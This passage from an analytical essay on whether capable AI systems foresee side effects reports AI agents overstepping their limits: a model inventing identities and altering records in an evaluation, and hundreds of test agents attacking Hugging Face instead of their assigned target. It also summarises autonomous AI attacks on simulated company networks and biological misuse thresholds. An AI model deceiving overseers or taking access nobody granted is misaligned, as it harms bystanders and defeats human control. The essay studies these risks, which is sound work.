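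In the experiments, the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. The paper concludes that failures of capable AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, this weakens Loosemore's reply, since he expected incoherence to keep a system from becoming capable. It also weakens step 3, because an agent may check for a danger on one attempt and not on the next.

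The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed. If an agent should never overstep but does so with probability p, its total error is p, made up of a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 1 − p. By this measure, Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's exercise was about 79% incoherent and Astra's in September about 71%. The conduct of the agents that had the chance to attack Hugging Face was less than 10% incoherent, because nearly all of them joined. However, those agents were influencing one another, so their decisions were not independent.

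These calculations extend the paper's method to incidents that its experiments did not cover, and they show a limit of the method. Mythos 5 overstepped in a minority of runs, but in the worst one it pursued its aim steadily for as long as it could, inventing identities and altering records. Its conduct looks accidental across many runs but planned within that run, because an agent can be inconsistent about whether to deceive someone and still be consistent once it has started.

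The maintainer has to deal with a harmful run even if most others were harmless. The fault's rarity also makes it harder for the developer to find. At AISI's overall rate of 10 runs in 122, someone who repeated the exercise ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would then reasonably conclude that the system worked.

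## General models, narrow tools and where the danger is likelier to lie

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on general models, trained on broad knowledge for many kinds of task. The fuzzer that turned "hello" into a JPEG was a narrow tool, built for a single kind of task. Pinker's four-step argument fails at different steps for general models and narrow tools.

A general model was trained on text about hospitals, bees and towns below dams. It plausibly passes steps 1 and 2, so the doubt is whether it recalls the relevant information (step 3) and acts on it (step 4), and a reminder can make it safer. A narrow tool fails at step 2. The program that scores molecules has no information about the patient's stomach, and telling it to be careful won't change that, so someone else has to know what it leaves out.

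### Competence across many fields

Some people think the danger must lie with general systems, because an AI able to destroy humanity would have to be competent in many fields. People could respond to an attack with medicine, police work, diplomacy or engineering, and a system that understood only one of these would lose to the others. Suppose a system faces ten kinds of opposition and overcomes each 95% of the time. It overcomes all ten about 60% of the time. If it knows nothing about one field and succeeds there only 10% of the time, its chance of overcoming all ten falls to about 6%.

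But competence in one field might be enough. A system could master a single technology, which could then do the damage without further help, as the rabbits did after Austin released them. Defenders of the view that catastrophe requires broad competence could answer that this is a disaster with a technology, in which an AI happened to play a part. That label may be sensible, but they would still be conceding that a narrow system could cause the disaster. A system needs broad competence to win a long contest with people, but not to release something harmful.

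### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler expects AI to become extremely capable without any one system being a general agent. He describes AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services, with agents as one kind of product among many. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

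The best argument for this picture is that customers pay for specific tasks. A firm that wants its contracts translated has no use for a translator that also makes plans for the firm, and a component with a definite job is easier for engineers to build and check. A large set of such components could do everything a general agent could.

Step 2 could hold even if Drexler is right and each service has a small job, because he separates the breadth of a system's task from the breadth of its knowledge. A translation service works better if it knows a lot about the world, since a translator who knows no medicine will make mistakes in a medical leaflet. Suppose someone asks such a service to translate an order to raise the water behind a dam. The service might know what happens to towns below dams, but its job is only to translate, so it has no reason to think about the town.

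| System | Task | Knowledge | Step most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that scores molecules | Narrow | Narrow | Step 2 |
| Drexler's translation service | Narrow | Broad | Step 3 |
| A general model acting as an agent | Broad | Broad | Steps 3 and 4 |

Drexler also proposes services that predict what people would approve of and could check the output of other services. One service would then carry out step 3 for the rest.

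One objection is that companies have not built AI this way. By 2026 they were selling agents that work for hours on open-ended jobs, with a single general model underneath. A more serious objection is that an AI given a bounded task may still act outside it. Each agent in OpenAI's hacking test had one program to break into, and hundreds of them attacked another company instead. Drexler grants that services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he says further study is needed on the conditions that would keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

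### Weeding out systems without common sense

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the ordinary way organisations adopt technology will screen out the kind of AI that Pinker finds absurd. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to behave well in unimportant settings before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a machine that took its orders too literally would never be put in control of anything dangerous.

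They support this with the history of high-stakes software. They had earlier compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, partly because complicated models are hard to check. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe enough to justify the next.

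However, one of their own examples shows how a tool can pass its tests and fail in use. Epic, a medical software company, built a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The program was relying on a sign of sepsis that held no information about the cause and came too late to be useful.

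Testing also finds only the faults that testers can see, which was the weakness in Loosemore's argument too.

A third difficulty is that a system may do harm before anyone decides to deploy it. A system that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody granted it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accordingly treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during development as well as after release.

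Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main defences should lie outside the AI, in well-protected infrastructure and human control over important decisions. They expect agents trained to pursue a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. Some of the agents of 2026 count against that expectation, because they had a badly chosen aim and were highly effective. But the essay's point about common sense has held up well. Companies have mostly discarded systems that misunderstand requests, and those that remain are general models with a good grasp of what people mean. This selection makes step 2 more likely to hold but leaves steps 3 and 4 in doubt.

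### General models attacking networks

The clearest evidence that general models can be dangerous comes from hacking. AISI builds simulated company networks and tells AI agents to attack them. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

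In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A system with one try at each of 32 independent steps would need about a 96% chance of success on each step to complete them all three times in ten, and about 98% to do so six times in ten. The agents could retry a step, so their individual tries may have been less reliable, though retrying sensibly also requires a causal model.

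Those ranges were weakly defended. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder one, with stronger security and no route planted by its builders. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models searched methodically. AISI, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), said they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools.

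There are good reasons not to read too much into the result:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Nobody was watching the network for intruders or responding to them.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put out of reach.
- The network was small and had no real users, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

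The number of runs is also small. If both Astra models had the same true success rate of only 88%, they would still succeed 23 times in a row about 5% of the time.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking, Critical, in September. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. The second condition is close to step 1, since a model that starts from a broad goal has to do its own planning. OpenAI was judging its own product, but AISI's later test supports the same conclusion.

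None of this tests step 2, because the simulated company had no patients, customers or neighbours for the agents to harm or consider. The agents showed the kind of knowledge an exploit writer has, which covers only the network. As general models, they had almost certainly learned what hospitals use computers for, but their success is not evidence of that. AISI could find out more by adding a clinic's computers to a range and seeing whether agents left them alone without being told to.

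Cheap attacks can also be repeated many times, so rare mistakes add up. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 such runs. If an agent did serious damage to bystanders in only one run in a thousand, it would still do so about six times.

### Finding flaws with and without understanding

General models have less of an advantage at finding flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. It combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

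The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to about 3.6 times their 2025 level in May 2026, soon after some of these organisations gained access to the model. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The security company AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview.

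The model did poorly on curl, a data-transfer program whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Only one of the five flaws it reported was real, and that one was minor. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was much better than those tools. He did call AI tools in general "significantly better" than traditional programs that analyse code. He acknowledges that his judgement concerns a single, unusually well-checked program.

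Fuzzers remain good at finding inputs that crash a program, but *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that they struggle with logic bugs, where a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. A cash machine that pays out twice for one withdrawal may never crash, so only someone who knows what it should do will notice the fault.

Combining general models with narrow tools can work well. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which language models choose suspicious places in a program and a fuzzer tests them. The system found 36 of the 40 flaws in a set of test cases, including 9 of the 12 hardest. It also found 41 previously unreported flaws in real software, and its maintainers have confirmed 26 of them so far.

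Fuzzers and small models can supply parts of an attack, but in 2026 the systems known to carry out a whole attack were general models. AISI's tests did not include specialised hacking systems, so they don't rule out that a narrow system could do it.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

Narrow tools may matter more in biology than in hacking. Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models could make existing knowledge available to more people, while biological design tools could increase the worst harm that skilled people can do. These tools are trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins.

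A language model trained on medical and historical texts has a good deal of information about what disease does to a society. It can refuse to help, which is step 4 applied to someone else's plan. A design tool cannot refuse on those grounds, because its data contain no information about what a user wants or who might get hurt. The user has to supply that knowledge, so the tool would give the same answer to an expert with good judgement and a reckless one.

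OpenAI and Anthropic define their danger levels by how much a system could help someone cause harm. OpenAI's framework rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or could do all the work on its own. Anthropic also treats known and novel weapons separately. These thresholds concern intended harm. A model could cross one whether or not it would foresee an accident, so a high rating is no evidence of foresight.

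The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

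With only nine completions, the trial could have missed a considerable effect. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and nobody has published a similar trial of the 2026 models. Still, the trial suggests that knowing facts and being able to carry out physical work are separate skills. This supports step 1, because a dangerous plan in biology needed more than answers from a chatbot, at least in 2025.

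The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned from independent experts, reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. It found that few specialised biological tools have any safeguards. The systems with the least knowledge of consequences therefore also tend to have the least protection.

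### Uneven skill within one model

A general model is not equally good at everything it was trained on, so it can resemble a narrow tool at some tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts this with people, whose ability at one task often indicates their ability at similar ones. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The small ones still count, so he has 190. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

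To foresee a side effect, an agent has to notice the one detail that matters in a long record, such as a computer name that suggests a hospital, when nothing in its instructions points to it. An agent that can be distracted by irrelevant details may also miss a relevant one.

Researchers disagree about why models are uneven. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a model has to learn about the world to predict text well, though he also says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Developers now also train agents by having them practise on computers, where they see the results of their actions. That practice mostly teaches agents what helps with the task, so it may improve their hacking much faster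 than their attention to bystanders.

Alexander's figure for how far abilities rise together gives a rough idea of how far foresight could lag behind hacking. If one factor explains 80% of the variation in each of two skills, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between the skills is 0.8. If scores are also normally distributed, a system whose hacking is two standard deviations above average has an expected foresight 1.6 standard deviations above average. Its foresight has about a one in six chance of being less than one standard deviation above average, and almost no chance of being below average. This assumes that foresight rises with general ability as test scores do. The gap between what agents know about risks and how they behave suggests that this is only partly true.

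Weak spots can also disappear quickly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, and about a month later AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished it. If a developer relies on a weakness to keep a system harmless, the next update may remove that protection before anyone has tested whether the system's caution has also improved.

### When a general model or a person directs narrow tools

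In most serious uses of narrow tools, either a person, as with the intelligence agency and its hacking system, or a general model, as in *FuzzingBrain V2*, decides what the tools should do and how to use the results. Only whoever directs the work is in a position to foresee its side effects, because the tool returns only what it measures.

A general model would direct narrow tools better than many people would, at least in terms of knowledge. A chemist using a design tool may know little about farming, and a programmer using a fuzzer may never have thought about hospitals, but a general model has been trained on text about both. Connecting narrow tools to general models could therefore repair step 2, provided the model has access to enough of the plan and checks it for side effects.

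Some side effects come from the kind of action, and others from the particular thing the tool has produced. A director looking for a headache pill may know that painkillers often damage the stomach. When the tool proposes a new molecule, neither the director nor the tool can predict whether this one will. The director can still foresee the risk and order tests before anyone takes the pill, as long as it recognises that a high binding score is not evidence about stomach damage. It would have more trouble foreseeing a kind of harm that no known molecule has caused.

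Dividing the work can hide side effects even when every part of the system has broad knowledge. Suppose a general model splits a job among five copies of itself. One copy finds that a computer controls a town's water pumps, and another finds that the plan will restart that computer. Together, these facts make the danger obvious. If each fact is equally likely to reach any copy, the same copy gets both 20% of the time. Otherwise the coordinating model has to combine them from the copies' reports. If each copy reports such a fact 30% of the time, both reach the coordinator 9% of the time, so the chance that either a copy or the coordinator has both is about 27%. Longer reports would help, but the coordinator would have more to read and would be more likely to miss the important line.

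People are in charge of most of these arrangements and may know less than the systems they direct. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, though it expected a person steering the agent to improve the results. That person may also steer the agent away from questions that would slow the work down. A general model might warn about the hospitals, and the person could tell it to carry on. The person making the decision would then have the knowledge, and step 4 would fail with a human instead of a machine.

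A general model can also build a narrow tool itself, as the Astra models did in AISI's test. The model may understand the consequences of running the tool very well when it writes it, but once the tool is running elsewhere, it works without that understanding. If the tool can copy itself, so does every copy. Morris knew of the danger of extra copies of his worm, but he was at Cornell when the computers it had reached started to crash.
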